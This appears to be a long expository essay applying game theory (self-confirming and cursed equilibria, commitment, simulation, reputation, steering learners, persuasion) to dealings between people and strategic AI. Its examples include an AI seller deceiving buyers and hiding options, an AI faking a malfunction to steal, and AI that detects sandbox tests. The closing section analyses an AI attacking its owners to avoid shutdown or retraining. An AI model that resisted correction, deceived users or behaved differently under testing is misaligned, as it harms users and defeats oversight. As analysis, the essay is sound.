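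Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of options whose odds are unknown, also matters. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015) show in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* that more of it allows more self-confirming equilibria, because people learn the odds of what they usually do and avoid everything else. In the quote game, ambiguity aversion has the opposite effect. Comparing is worth a sure 8, while the buyer has never learned the odds that come with accepting. A buyer who judges each option by its worst possible result would therefore compare.

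Formenti considers players who suspect that all their models of the situation are wrong, which is a reasonable attitude towards an unfamiliar AI. A mixed Nash equilibrium need not be self-confirming for such players. In the Nash equilibrium of the quote game, for example, the buyer is indifferent between accepting and comparing. If she worries that her 50% estimate is wrong, she will prefer to compare, because the payoff from comparing doesn't depend on the estimate. Like the distrust in the quantal response model, her worry means that the AI has to be fair more often in equilibrium.

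### Losses that players cannot see

Fudenberg and Levine use data from laboratory games to estimate how much players lose through such ignorance. They calculate how much more each player could have earned, given how the others actually played, and divide the losses into "knowing" losses, which the player could recognise from what she had already seen, and "unknowing" losses, which she could have discovered only by trying something else.

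In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. A responder who rejects money knows what she is giving up, but a proposer who offers too much doesn't know that the responder would have accepted less. The proposers' unknowing losses were three to five times the responders' knowing losses. In the centipede game, players who stopped too early lost seven times as much as those who gave money away at the end.

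These figures show that not knowing how others would respond can be expensive, even in simple games between similar people. They are weaker evidence about what the players believed. Someone who offers half the money because she thinks it's fair may know that the other player would accept less. The subjects also played too few rounds for us to assume that they had reached an equilibrium.

### Beliefs about a whole strategy

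A player in a repeated game can form beliefs about an opponent's entire strategy, including how it changes over time. Kalai and Lehrer, in *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games*, call a set of strategies a subjective equilibrium if each is a best response to the player's own beliefs and those beliefs assign the correct probabilities to the course of play. Further evidence can then only strengthen the beliefs. If everyone sees all the actions, the players behave approximately as they would in some Nash equilibrium.

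*Subjective Games and Equilibria* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) drops the assumption that players know what game they are playing. Each player has only her own estimate of what her actions lead to. If she keeps choosing what seems best and learning from the results, play converges to a subjective equilibrium. This model describes a person's dealings with an unfamiliar AI better than Nash equilibrium does, but it doesn't imply that either side understands the other.

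Kalai and Lehrer also showed that Bayesian players eventually learn to predict each other if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives some probability, however small, to the other's actual strategy. Bayesian players start with a probability for each strategy the other might be using and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule. When the grain of truth condition holds, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

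Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI always pads its quotes and a 99% chance that it quotes fairly nine times in ten. After every repair, she learns from an inspector's report whether the quote was padded. A padded quote is ten times as likely if the AI always pads, so each one multiplies her odds that it always pads by ten. After two padded quotes she puts the chance that the AI always pads at about 50%, and after three at 91%. If she had started at zero, no number of padded quotes would have raised her estimate.

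A person may well give zero probability to what a highly capable AI is doing. Suppose the AI pads every third quote, while the buyer assumes that each quote has the same unknown chance of being padded. She would learn that a third of the quotes are padded and accept them all, for an average payoff of 8.67. If she noticed the pattern and compared only on every third repair, she would get 9.33. But her assumption rules out such a pattern, so she will never discover it. A real AI's quotes might depend on how she words her messages, the age of her car and what thousands of other customers did.

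This problem also affects idealized rational agents. Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) describes a version of matching pennies in which the prizes are snacks such as ice cream and crisps, and neither player knows how much the other likes them. A player will randomize only if heads and tails seem equally good to her. If her tastes could have been anything within some range, the chance of an exact tie is zero, so she always has a definite favourite. But if both players could predict each other's choice, the one about to lose would switch. So in each round at least one of them is predicting badly.

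Foster and Young prove that far-sighted players have the same problem in some games, whatever their beliefs and however they learn. The players' average behaviour might still look like equilibrium to an observer. The quote game has the same circular structure, so even two perfectly rational players could fail to predict each other if their payoffs are private.

Some programs could in theory satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of strategies that includes every strategy a computer could carry out, as well as the best responses to beliefs about that class. It uses a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that lets programs predict other programs that use the same device. Bayesian players with beliefs over this class approach Nash equilibrium in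 any known repeated game. Foster and Young's result doesn't contradict this, because their players don't know each other's payoffs, which can vary continuously.

Ordinary programs can approximate these strategies as closely as we like, but they can't compute how close the approximation is. The result therefore gives some reason to expect very powerful AI systems to learn to predict each other, but little reason to expect a person to predict such a system, since her beliefs would have to cover the same enormous class of strategies.

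*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to AI agents that predict their own actions as well as those of others. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates even though defecting is dominant. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with a grain of truth approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent best responds to beliefs that include its similarity to the others. A person and an AI seller have different options and probably think quite differently, so neither should treat its own choice as strong evidence about the other's.

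### Options a buyer has never thought of

A patient buyer who wrongly believes that comparing prices is a waste of time might test that belief, but patience doesn't help a buyer who doesn't know she can compare prices.

The economists Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper developed a model of this in which each player may see only part of the game. In the quote game, the AI sees the whole game, while an unaware buyer thinks she can only accept. The outcome is the same as with the trusting buyer.

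This can last only if nothing the players do makes her aware of her other option. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) therefore adds to self-confirming equilibrium the condition that each player's awareness stays constant during play. Some games have no equilibrium that meets this condition. *Self-confirming Games* (2017) gives an example in which play reveals new possibilities to the players, so they are in effect playing a different game the next time they meet.

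An AI that advertised itself as cheaper than any other garage would have this effect, because it would remind buyers that other garages exist. An AI that wants to keep padding its quotes therefore has a reason not to mention other garages. Players can only become more aware, and a finite game has a limited number of options to discover, so the discoveries must eventually stop, but this may happen before the buyer learns that she can compare garages.

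### Plenty of evidence, wrongly interpreted

The trusting buyer and the unaware buyer both lack evidence. In other models, people have plenty of evidence but interpret it using assumptions that are too simple. Suppose nine repairs in ten are small, and the AI always quotes them fairly because everyone knows what a wiper blade costs. The other tenth are large, with payoffs ten times those in the table, and the AI pads the quote if it expects the buyer to accept. The buyer assumes that the AI pads all repairs at the same rate.

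Berk-Nash equilibrium, which Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016, applies to such players. Each player has a set of models, none of which may be true. In equilibrium, she believes only in those that fit her evidence best and chooses a best response to them. Formenti explains that the measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger the worse a model predicts what the player observes. For a buyer who learns afterwards whether each quote was padded and believes in a single padding rate r, the measure is

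−[0.1 ln r + 0.9 ln(1 − r)].

This is smallest when r is 0.1. She therefore expects 90% of quotes to be fair, whatever the repair. Accepting the quote for the large repair seems to be worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96, more than the 80 from comparing. She accepts and gets 60. She may keep losing 20 on each large repair, because she never asks whether a single rate is the right model.

Philippe Jehiel's analogy-based expectations (2005) lead to the same mistake in another way. Players sort situations into groups, learn the average behaviour in each group, and expect it in every situation in that group. A buyer who reads in a magazine that 90% of the AI's quotes are fair could expect that rate for every repair. The figure is correct, but it misleads her about large repairs. Separate figures for small and large repairs would solve the problem.

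In 2010, David Ettinger and Jehiel built a theory of deception on this idea. Suppose 40% of AI sellers always quote fairly. The other 60% are opportunists, which quote fairly on small repairs and pad large ones. A buyer needs one small repair and then one large one. She knows that opportunists quote fairly half the time, but not that their fairness depends on the size of the repair.

After a fair quote on the small repair, she puts the chance that the seller is honest at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 57%. She therefore sees a 79% chance that the next quote will be fair, and accepts it. But both kinds of seller quote fairly on small repairs, so she has learned nothing about the seller from the first quote, and an opportunist can gain her trust by giving one. The true chance that the seller is honest is still 40%, so she should compare.

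In cursed equilibrium, which Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2005, players know how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information. Suppose an AI sells used cars and knows which are good. Half the cars are good. A good car is worth 10 to the buyer and 8 to the AI, while a bad one is worth 2 to the buyer and nothing to the AI. If the buyer offers 5, the AI sells only when the car is bad, so she loses 3 whenever she buys.

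A "fully cursed" buyer knows that the AI accepts half of such offers, but she thinks its decision has nothing to do with quality, so she expects a car worth 6 on average and offers 5. Eyster and Rabin measure the strength of this mistake with a number χ from 0 to 1. A buyer with a given χ expects a car worth 2 + 4χ on average, so she offers 5 if χ is above 0.75. The more private information the AI has, the more often such a mistake can hurt her.

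One comparison would correct a trusting buyer who is certain that quotes are fair. It might do little for someone who mixes large and small repairs together, because she would count it as one more observation in the same average. People who make cursed mistakes might learn if they repeatedly bought bad cars, but most people don't buy enough cars for that.

### Where do the false beliefs come from?

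The main objection to self-confirming equilibrium is that it permits almost any belief about what players don't observe, so an economist can explain a puzzling outcome by choosing a false belief that produces it. The concept rules out some outcomes. In the quote game, for example, the AI can't keep padding quotes for a buyer who always compares. But the concept doesn't determine whether the buyer will be trusting.

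One response is to allow only beliefs that make sense given what players know about each other's payoffs. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) does this by combining self-confirming equilibrium with rationalizability. If the buyer knows the AI's payoffs, and knows that it is rational and has seen her accept every time, she can work out that it must be padding her quotes, so she compares.

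The trusting equilibrium can therefore last only if she is mistaken about the AI's objective or hasn't thought about it. For example, she may think of the AI as a neutral price list because most of the software she uses doesn't bargain with her. This explanation is more specific than "she believes quotes are fair", and we can check it by asking her.

The false belief can also come from accurate experience. Suppose a buyer starts with the belief she would hold after seeing two fair quotes and three padded ones, so she puts the chance of a fair quote at 40%. She compares, so the AI quotes Fair. After two such quotes her estimate rises to four in seven, or 57%, and she begins to accept. The AI then begins to pad. Her evidence was accurate, but she collected it while she was still comparing.

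We could test this story. Buyers who stopped checking the AI's prices should now be overpaying, and they should be surprised to learn it. If they already know and just don't want the trouble of comparing prices, a false belief isn't the explanation.

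## Commitment, prediction and memory: when each side gains

An inspector who published how often the AI pads its quotes would correct buyers' false beliefs, but could also help the AI. If the inspector reports that 51% of quotes are Fair, accepting is worth 8.04 to a buyer and comparing is worth 8, so she accepts. The AI then earns 4 on each of the 49% of quotes it pads, an average of 1.96 per repair, compared with 0 in the Nash equilibrium.

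A player's commitment value, or Stackelberg value, is the payoff it gets when it fixes a strategy first and the other player responds. The AI's commitment value is 2, and its payoff approaches this value as its share of Fair quotes falls towards 50%. The exact AI in the quantal response model could not make this commitment, because buyers knew it would pad whenever padding raised its payoff.

The buyer can also gain by going first. If the AI knows that she compares 81% of the time, padding would lose it an average of 0.05 per repair, so it always quotes Fair. She then gets 10 when she accepts and 8 when she compares, an average of 8.38. Her commitment value is 8.4, and the AI earns 0.

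Now suppose the AI can correctly predict every choice she makes, even one decided by a coin toss, and she knows this. The AI pads when she is going to accept, which gives her 6, and quotes Fair when she is going to compare, which gives her 8. She therefore always compares, and the AI gains nothing from its predictions.

The AI earns more when its predictions are secret, because it can then inflate only the quotes a buyer is going to accept, as it did when it could recognise accepters.

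| Situation | AI's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 8 |
| The buyer knows that the AI is fair just over 50% of the time | About 2 | About 8 |
| The AI knows that the buyer compares just over 80% of the time | 0 | About 8.4 |
| The AI predicts each choice, and the buyer knows it | 0 | 8 |
| The AI secretly predicts a buyer who compares 80% of the time | 0.8 | 7.6 |

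Against a careful buyer, a weighted coin and a trusted inspector would therefore earn the AI more than a perfect model of her mind.

The buyer must know how often the AI is fair without knowing whether a particular quote is. If she could see that a quote was padded, she would compare, so the AI could do no better than quote Fair every time and earn 0. This makes the commitment hard to verify, because one padded quote is consistent with being fair 51% of the time. Telling a seller that is fair 51% of the time from one that is fair 45% of the time, with reasonable confidence, takes nearly 300 quotes. The inspector can collect that many, but a single buyer can't.

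Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, studied finite two-player games in which one player, the leader, commits to a mixed strategy. They proved that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as that player's Nash and correlated equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game.

If the leader commits to a Nash equilibrium strategy, the follower may be indifferent between several replies, at least one of which is as good for the leader as the follower's equilibrium mixture. The leader can usually change the strategy slightly so that the follower prefers that reply. In the quote game, the AI does this by being fair 51% of the time instead of 50%. Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players.

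### Simulating the other player

A person may be able to find out what an AI will do by running a copy of it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to learn the other's action in advance.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. But Bobble could instruct the AI to pretend to malfunction and take all $150,000. Alice has no way to check, so she leaves her money in the bank.

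Suppose Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to test in a sandbox whether the AI will cooperate. In one equilibrium, she does this five times in six and otherwise trusts the AI, while Bobble instructs it to steal 7% of the time. Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating. If the AI steals, Bobble gets $150,000 one time in six, which also averages $25,000. Alice gains $16,250 on average whether she checks or not. There is still another equilibrium in which she refuses to deal with Bobble.

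If checking becomes cheaper, Bobble steals less often in the first equilibrium, but Alice still has to check five times in six to keep Bobble indifferent. If someone pays Alice to check, she always does, so Bobble is in effect a leader who commits to a single action, and its best commitment is to cooperate. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap enough simulation makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players.

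In the quote game, simulation helps only the buyer. Suppose she can pay 0.5 to simulate the AI and learn whether its quote will be padded, and she then compares only if it will be. In equilibrium she simulates 80% of the time and accepts without checking 20% of the time, and the AI quotes fairly 75% of the time. She gets 9 and the AI still gets 0. Simulation reveals the AI's actual choice, so the AI can't profit by committing to a mixture.

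Being able to simulate can also make a player worse off. In the following game from Kovařík and colleagues, the simulator chooses the row and her payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

When the players choose simultaneously, Left is dominant for the column player, so the row player chooses Down and gets 2. But if the column player knows that the row player will simulate him, he expects her to answer Left with Down, which gives him 1, and Right with Up, which gives him 2. He therefore chooses Right, and she gets only 1. She would do better if she could convince him that she wasn't going to simulate him.

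Simulation can harm both players when cooperation depends on privacy. Suppose two people could start a profitable business, and one of them would then protect his share with a password. If the other can simulate his choice of password, she can steal the money. He foresees this and refuses to start the business.

Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, argues that a person could use simulation to outperform any AI in a long centipede game. Ismail assumes that the person can read the AI's program and best respond to it, but the AI can't predict the person. If the AI nearly always stops immediately, it does worse than ordinary people, who usually pass. If it passes often enough, the person can exploit its program and earn more than it does. Ismail concludes that no AI could be superhuman under these assumptions.

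The conclusion depends on defining "superhuman" as never earning less than the human opponent. An AI that passes instead of stopping immediately may earn less than the person but much more than it would have earned by stopping. Also, few people could work out the best response to a modern AI from its code.

Kovařík and colleagues also point out practical problems with simulation. A company could supply a fake copy of its AI, or change the AI after sharing the code. Simulation also requires that the AI can't tell it from the real situation, which may be harder to ensure as AI systems become more capable.

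### Building a reputation

Players who can't make a binding commitment may be able to build a reputation instead. In 1989, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a theorem about a player who faces a long series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees what happened before. Suppose the opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the player can only take the action it would most like to commit to. If the player is patient enough, it gets nearly the value of that commitment, or more, in every Nash equilibrium.

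Suppose thousands of clients like Alice consider Bobble's AI one after another. They can't run simulations, but an auditor later publishes whether the AI was set to cooperate with each client. A client hires the AI only if she thinks it is at least 80% likely to cooperate, because she gains $25,000 if it does and loses $100,000 if it doesn't. The first client thinks there is a 1% chance that Bobble is incapable of cheating.

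A client who refuses must think cooperation is no more than 80% likely. If the auditor then reports that the AI was set to cooperate, later clients multiply their estimate that Bobble can't cheat by at least 1/0.8, or 1.25. Twenty such refusals would raise the estimate from 1% to more than 86%, so no client would refuse after that. So if Bobble always cooperates, it can lose at most 20 clients, even if it is able to cheat.

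The auditor is essential to this example, because clients who refuse learn nothing themselves and could otherwise go on refusing forever.

In the quote game, a reputation for always being fair is worth nothing to the AI, because a Fair quote earns it 0. It needs a reputation for being fair slightly more than half the time. Fudenberg and Levine extended their theorem to mixed strategies in 1992, but buyers would still need evidence of how often the AI pads its quotes, and those who accept don't get that evidence when feedback is coarse.

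The patient player has an advantage here because it expects many more interactions than its opponents do. This advantage has little to do with intelligence. An AI that sells to thousands of people has it, but a simple company with a long history may too. The theorem also requires each opponent to care only about her own deal. A taxi firm that needs repairs every week might refuse a good offer now to get better ones later, and then the guarantee no longer holds in general.

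### Exploiting a player who learns

A player can also get its commitment value without an inspector if the other player learns from experience. Many learning programs are designed to have "no regret", meaning that over many rounds, playing the same action every time would not have earned noticeably more on average than the program did. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a player facing any such learner can get as close as it likes to its commitment value, provided the learner has no weakly dominated strategies.

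In the quote game, suppose the AI chooses each quote at random, with a 51% chance of Fair. Every time the buyer compares, she loses 0.04 on average relative to accepting. If she kept comparing in a tenth of the rounds, she would average 0.004 less per round than a buyer who always accepted. A no-regret learner must eventually close that gap, so she compares less and less often, and the AI's average payoff approaches 1.96. This assumes that she learns what each quote was worth to her.

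The AI can't do better than 2 in the long run. Always comparing would give the buyer 8, so if she has no regret she must average at least about 8. The players' payoffs never add up to more than 10, so the AI gets at most about 2. Deng and colleagues prove that in any game where the learner has only two actions, the other player can't do better than the commitment value in the long run. The same limit holds in zero-sum games.

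With three or more actions, the limit can fail for "mean-based" learners, which usually choose the action that would have earned the most so far. Several popular learning algorithms work this way. The following game is based on an example from Deng and colleagues, and each pair of payoffs lists the stronger player's first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
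| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The stronger player wants the learner to choose Right while it chooses Bottom. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle. If the stronger player commits to Bottom half the time or less, its payoff is at most 0 whatever the learner does. Its commitment value is therefore about 0.

Suppose the stronger player instead plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500 rounds. During the first half, Left earns the learner slightly more than Right, so the learner chooses Left and the stronger player gets 0 per round. At the end of this half, the learner's running totals are 5 for Left, 0 for Right and −500 for Middle.

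When the stronger player switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 per round, and its total soon falls below Right's. Middle is now the learner's best action, but it needs another 500 rounds to make up its earlier losses. The learner therefore chooses Right for almost all of the second half. This earns the stronger player 2 per round in those rounds and an average of nearly 1 over the whole game.

The learner has almost no regret by the usual measure, because choosing Middle in every round would have earned 0 overall. But switching to Middle only in the rounds where it chose Right would have gained nearly 500. A "no-swap-regret" learner avoids such losses, because it considers separately the rounds in which it chose each action. Deng and colleagues prove that nobody can get more than the commitment value from such a learner in the long run.

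*Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework* (Vundurthy, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the learner loses more from the other player's commitment. The learner uses fictitious play, meaning it best responds to how often the other player has taken each action. The other player knows both players' payoffs.

| | L | B | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 6, 10 | 10, 7 | 8, 2 |
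| D | 5, 1 | 15, 8 | 7, 9 |

If both players use fictitious play, they reach the Nash equilibrium at U and L, where the informed player gets 6 and the learner gets 10. The informed player could get 7 by always choosing D, which leads the learner to choose R. If it instead repeats a cycle of one U and five Ds, the learner is indifferent between B and R and chooses B under the paper's tie-breaking rule. The informed player then averages 14.17, and the learner's payoff falls to 7.83. Vundurthy and colleagues describe 14.17 as more than the Stackelberg payoff, but they compare it only with commitment to a single action. When a player can also commit to a mixture of actions, the Stackelberg payoff is 14.17.

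In these examples, the stronger player already knows what to commit to. If it has to find out by playing, the weaker player's learning rule affects how long this takes. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of actions against certain mean-based learners, but only polynomially against any no-swap-regret learner. So the learners best protected from losing more than the commitment value may also be easier to lead to that value.

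*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) uses "Stackelberg regret" to measure how far a leader falls short of the commitment value. This regret can be large if the leader misjudges the learner's payoffs. Suppose comparing is worth 9 to the buyer instead of 8, so she accepts only if the AI is fair more than 75% of the time. If the AI is fair 51% of the time, she learns to compare every time, and the AI loses 0.49 per repair on average.

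A leader facing several learners has a weaker guarantee. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the leader gets strictly less than its Stackelberg value. The leader can still guarantee itself the payoff it would get if it moved first and the learners then played a correlated equilibrium.

Few people buy enough repairs for these long-run results to apply to them. The results are more relevant to a buyer who uses a simple learning program to shop, especially if the seller knows which program it is.

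### How a simple player can extract concessions

A simple player who doesn't adapt to the stronger player may do better than the learners above, who do. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, study an infinitely repeated game in which the weaker player has to use a finite automaton and the stronger player can use any strategy. The automaton must be "connected", meaning the stronger player can move it from any internal state to any other.

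Gilboa and Samet prove that the stronger player has a dominant strategy in this game, meaning one that earns at least as much as any other strategy against every such automaton. The stronger player can experiment until it knows how the automaton works and then repeat whatever earns the most. A finite period of experimenting does not lower its payoff, because only the long-run average matters. And because the automaton is connected, no experiment permanently reduces what the stronger player can earn.

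But the weaker player can use this to "blackmail" the stronger one. She knows the stronger player will best respond to whatever automaton she chooses, so she can choose one whose best response suits her.

For example, suppose a person and an AI repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. The person uses this automaton, which starts in state A.

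| State | Her move | If the AI cooperates | If the AI defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cooperate | Go to B | Go to C |
| B | Defect | Go to A | Go to C |
| C | Defect | Go to B | Stay in C |

If the AI always cooperates, it alternates between 3 and 0 and averages 1.5. If it defects whenever she cooperates, it gets 4 but must then cooperate for two rounds, earning 0 in each, before she cooperates again. That averages 1.33. If it always defects, it averages 1. Its best response is therefore to cooperate every time, even though she defects every other round and averages 3.5.

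With a larger automaton, she could demand almost everything above the AI's security level of 1, and her average payoff would approach 3.67. Even if the AI understood her automaton perfectly, it could do no better than accept.

The weaker player has the advantage here because she fixed her strategy first. If the AI could commit to defecting against every automaton that demanded more than an equal share, she would do better to choose one that gave them 3 each. She also needs the AI to believe that she won't change her automaton if it resists, because it would have reason to resist if it expected her to give in after a few bad rounds.

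Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, explain why the automaton has to be connected. A "vengeful" automaton might punish the stronger player forever for a single early move. Different automata could punish different first moves, so no strategy would be best against all of them. Fortnow and Whang recover a weaker version of the theorem by giving the stronger player a grace period, after which it only has to do as well as possible from its current position.

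Their results also show that the AI can take a very long time to learn how a simple automaton behaves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an automaton with 21 states can defect until the AI plays a secret sequence of 20 moves. For any strategy the AI uses, there is such a sequence that it won't play in its first million or so moves. A player who wants concessions should therefore make her demands easy to discover, or announce them.

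In zero-sum games the weaker player loses this power, because she can't reward the stronger player without hurting herself. Gilboa and Samet prove that the stronger player can then hold any finite automaton to its security level in the long run. An automaton that can't randomise may have a much lower security level than a player who can. In matching pennies with a stake of 1, a player who tosses her coin fairly guarantees an average of 0. An automaton without randomness eventually becomes predictable, so the stronger player can learn to win every round and hold it to −1. Fortnow and Whang show that in this game the learning takes a polynomial number of rounds.

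The stronger player needs far more memory than its opponent to keep this advantage. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) shows that when two finite automata play a repeated zero-sum game, one needs exponentially more states than the other to keep a lasting advantage. If it has, for example, only the square or cube of the other's number of states, the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round as the automata grow.

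### Resisting persuasion with little memory

A person with limited memory may also have to learn from an AI that is trying to persuade her. *Asymmetric Rationality* (Liu and Miao, 2025, revised October 2026) studies a receiver with a fixed number of memory states and a fully rational sender who wants the receiver to make a particular decision, whatever the truth.

Suppose an AI seller knows whether a car needs a new engine, and the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. The AI always wants her to buy an engine. It can run as many tests as it likes, each correct 70% of the time. It can't fake a result, but it can stop testing whenever it wants. The buyer wants an engine only if the car needs one, and for her, buying one she doesn't need is as bad as not buying one she does.

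The buyer has three memory states. She starts in the middle, moves up after a result in favour of a new engine and moves down after a result against it. If she reaches the top state, she buys an engine and ignores further results. If the AI stops while she is in the bottom state, she doesn't buy, and if it stops while she is in the middle, she tosses a coin.

The AI can manipulate this completely, although it looks reasonable. Even if the engine is fine, each test has a 30% chance of a misleading result. The AI keeps testing until she reaches the top state, which takes about 11 tests on average if the engine is fine. All the test results are genuine, but she always buys an engine, so she is right only half the time.

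She can fix this by making the bottom state final as well. The first test result then determines her decision, because she ignores everything after it. If the AI runs no tests, she doesn't buy, so the AI runs one, and she makes the right decision 70% of the time. Liu and Miao prove that this is the best she can do with three states.

They also prove that a protocol of this general form is at least as good as any other with the same number of states. The protocol has two final states, one for each decision. In every other state, she would choose the option the AI dislikes if the AI stopped testing, so the AI is always willing to continue.

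This protection uses up exactly one memory state. With m states and a strategic sender, the best payoff a receiver can approach is the same as with m − 1 states and a sender that doesn't try to influence her. The following figures are for tests that are right 70% of the time.

| Memory states | Right decisions if the sender is strategic | Right decisions if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 70% |
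| 3 | 70% | 84% |
| 4 | 84% | 93% |
| 5 | 93% | 97% |

The loss is large for a receiver with very few states but becomes small as her memory grows. With four or more states, she can get as close as she likes to these figures against a strategic sender but can't reach them.

To get close, she has to hesitate. With five states, she starts in the middle and needs at least two more results on one side than on the other to decide. If she always decides as soon as she has them, she is right 84% of the time. If instead a confirming result one step from a decision makes her decide only 10% of the time, and leaves her where she is the other 90%, she is right 91% of the time. The randomness partly makes up for the memory she lacks, because she now usually needs several confirming results before she decides.

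Some of the resulting behaviour looks irrational. The buyer hesitates before deciding, then ignores free and accurate information even though her decision may be wrong. Two buyers with the same protocol can also see the same results and reach opposite decisions. Liu and Miao argue that people who stop listening once they have made up their minds may be protecting themselves from manipulation. This is plausible, but people may stop listening for other reasons, such as boredom, and Liu and Miao call for more experiments.

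Liu and Miao assume that the receiver commits to the best protocol and that the sender sees it before the game starts. Finding the best protocol is a difficult mathematical problem, and a person who can remember only a few things may not be able to solve it. Liu and Miao suggest that evolution may have solved it for her, or that a designer may solve it for an organisation. The second suggestion seems more convincing for dealings with AI. For example, a regulator could decide in advance how many safety tests a company may run and what result would settle the matter.

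The protection also depends on the AI being unable to fake or hide test results. If the AI could write the test reports, it would report whatever led her to buy, and final states would not help.

### Anger as a commitment

People who can't design a protocol may still have emotions that commit them to a course of action. Suppose an AI and a person play the ultimatum game, and the AI proposes how to divide $10. If she cares only about money, she accepts any positive amount, so the AI offers her as little as it can. But if the AI knows she would angrily reject anything below $4, it offers her $4 and keeps $6. She gets more because she is willing to act against her own interests, though she may never have to.

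Heller and Winter (2013), in *Rule Rationality*, study how people can gain a strategic advantage by applying one rule of thumb to several different games, if their opponents can observe the rule. For example, a person might reject insulting offers everywhere, including in one-off deals where it costs her money. Each rejection looks like a mistake on its own, but the rule may still benefit her if it leads others to treat her better.

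An AI that reads emotions accurately may therefore offer an angry person more. If it can't tell who is angry, it has to consider how common such people are. Suppose it estimates that 20% of people would reject $1 and everyone would accept $4. Offering $1 earns it $7.20 on average and offering $4 earns $6, so it offers $1. The angry person rejects this and gets nothing. If more than a third of people would reject $1, the AI offers everyone $4, which also benefits people who would have accepted $1.

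People can also pretend to be angry. If those who would accept $1 can convincingly threaten to reject it, the AI can't use threats to identify who is serious. It then goes back to choosing one offer for everyone.

Anger loses its value if the AI commits first. Suppose a company's AI can make only one offer, $1, and no customer's reaction can change it. An angry customer who rejects the offer loses $1 and gains nothing. If enough customers rejected it, the company might still have to raise its offer, but no single customer has a financial reason to do so.

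The AI can also prevent the anger. A person who would reject $1 out of $10 may happily accept $1 if she thinks there is only $2 to divide. The AI then doesn't need to overcome her commitment to reject unfair offers, because she doesn't know the offer is unfair.

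## Which conclusions about dominance survive

A rational player who knows her own payoffs will choose a strictly dominant strategy if she has one, whatever she believes about her opponent. By contrast, what an angry person gets in the ultimatum game depends on who commits first and on what she knows about the money.

### Attack as a dominant strategy

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) uses a dominant strategy to predict conflict between humans and AI. In its model, an AI of roughly human ability has different goals from its owner. The owner would prefer an AI that shares more of the owner's goals, so the owner has reason to shut this one down or retrain it, and the law allows both. Either would keep the AI from achieving its current goals, so the AI has reason to resist.

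Each side can either ignore the other or attack it, which means trying to disempower it permanently. Shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as an attack by the humans. The humans' payoff is listed first.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Attacking pays 1000 more than ignoring if the other side attacks, and 2000 more if it doesn't. Attacking is therefore strictly dominant for both sides, although both would be better off if neither attacked, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

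Attack is the best response to every belief, so the prediction hardly depends on the solution concept. Mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium, and attack is the only rationalizable strategy. In a level-k model, a level-0 player might do anything, but everyone above level 0 attacks. Self-confirming equilibrium allows players to hold false beliefs, but they still attack.

Quantal response predicts that both sides will usually, but not always, attack. Suppose both sides have a precision of 0.001, so that a payoff difference of 1000 has the same effect as a difference of 1 at a precision of 1. If each side attacks with probability a, attacking is worth 2000 − 1000a more than ignoring. In equilibrium, a = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2 − a))), so each side attacks about 77% of the time. Both sides ignore each other only 5% of the time, but their errors raise the average payoff from 1000 to about 1630 each.

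Unequal precision gives the more precise player an advantage. If the AI never makes errors and the humans still have a precision of 0.001, the AI always attacks and the humans attack 73% of the time. The AI then gets 2076 on average and the humans get 731. This advantage comes entirely from making fewer errors, because deeper reasoning and better prediction don't improve a player's payoff in this game.

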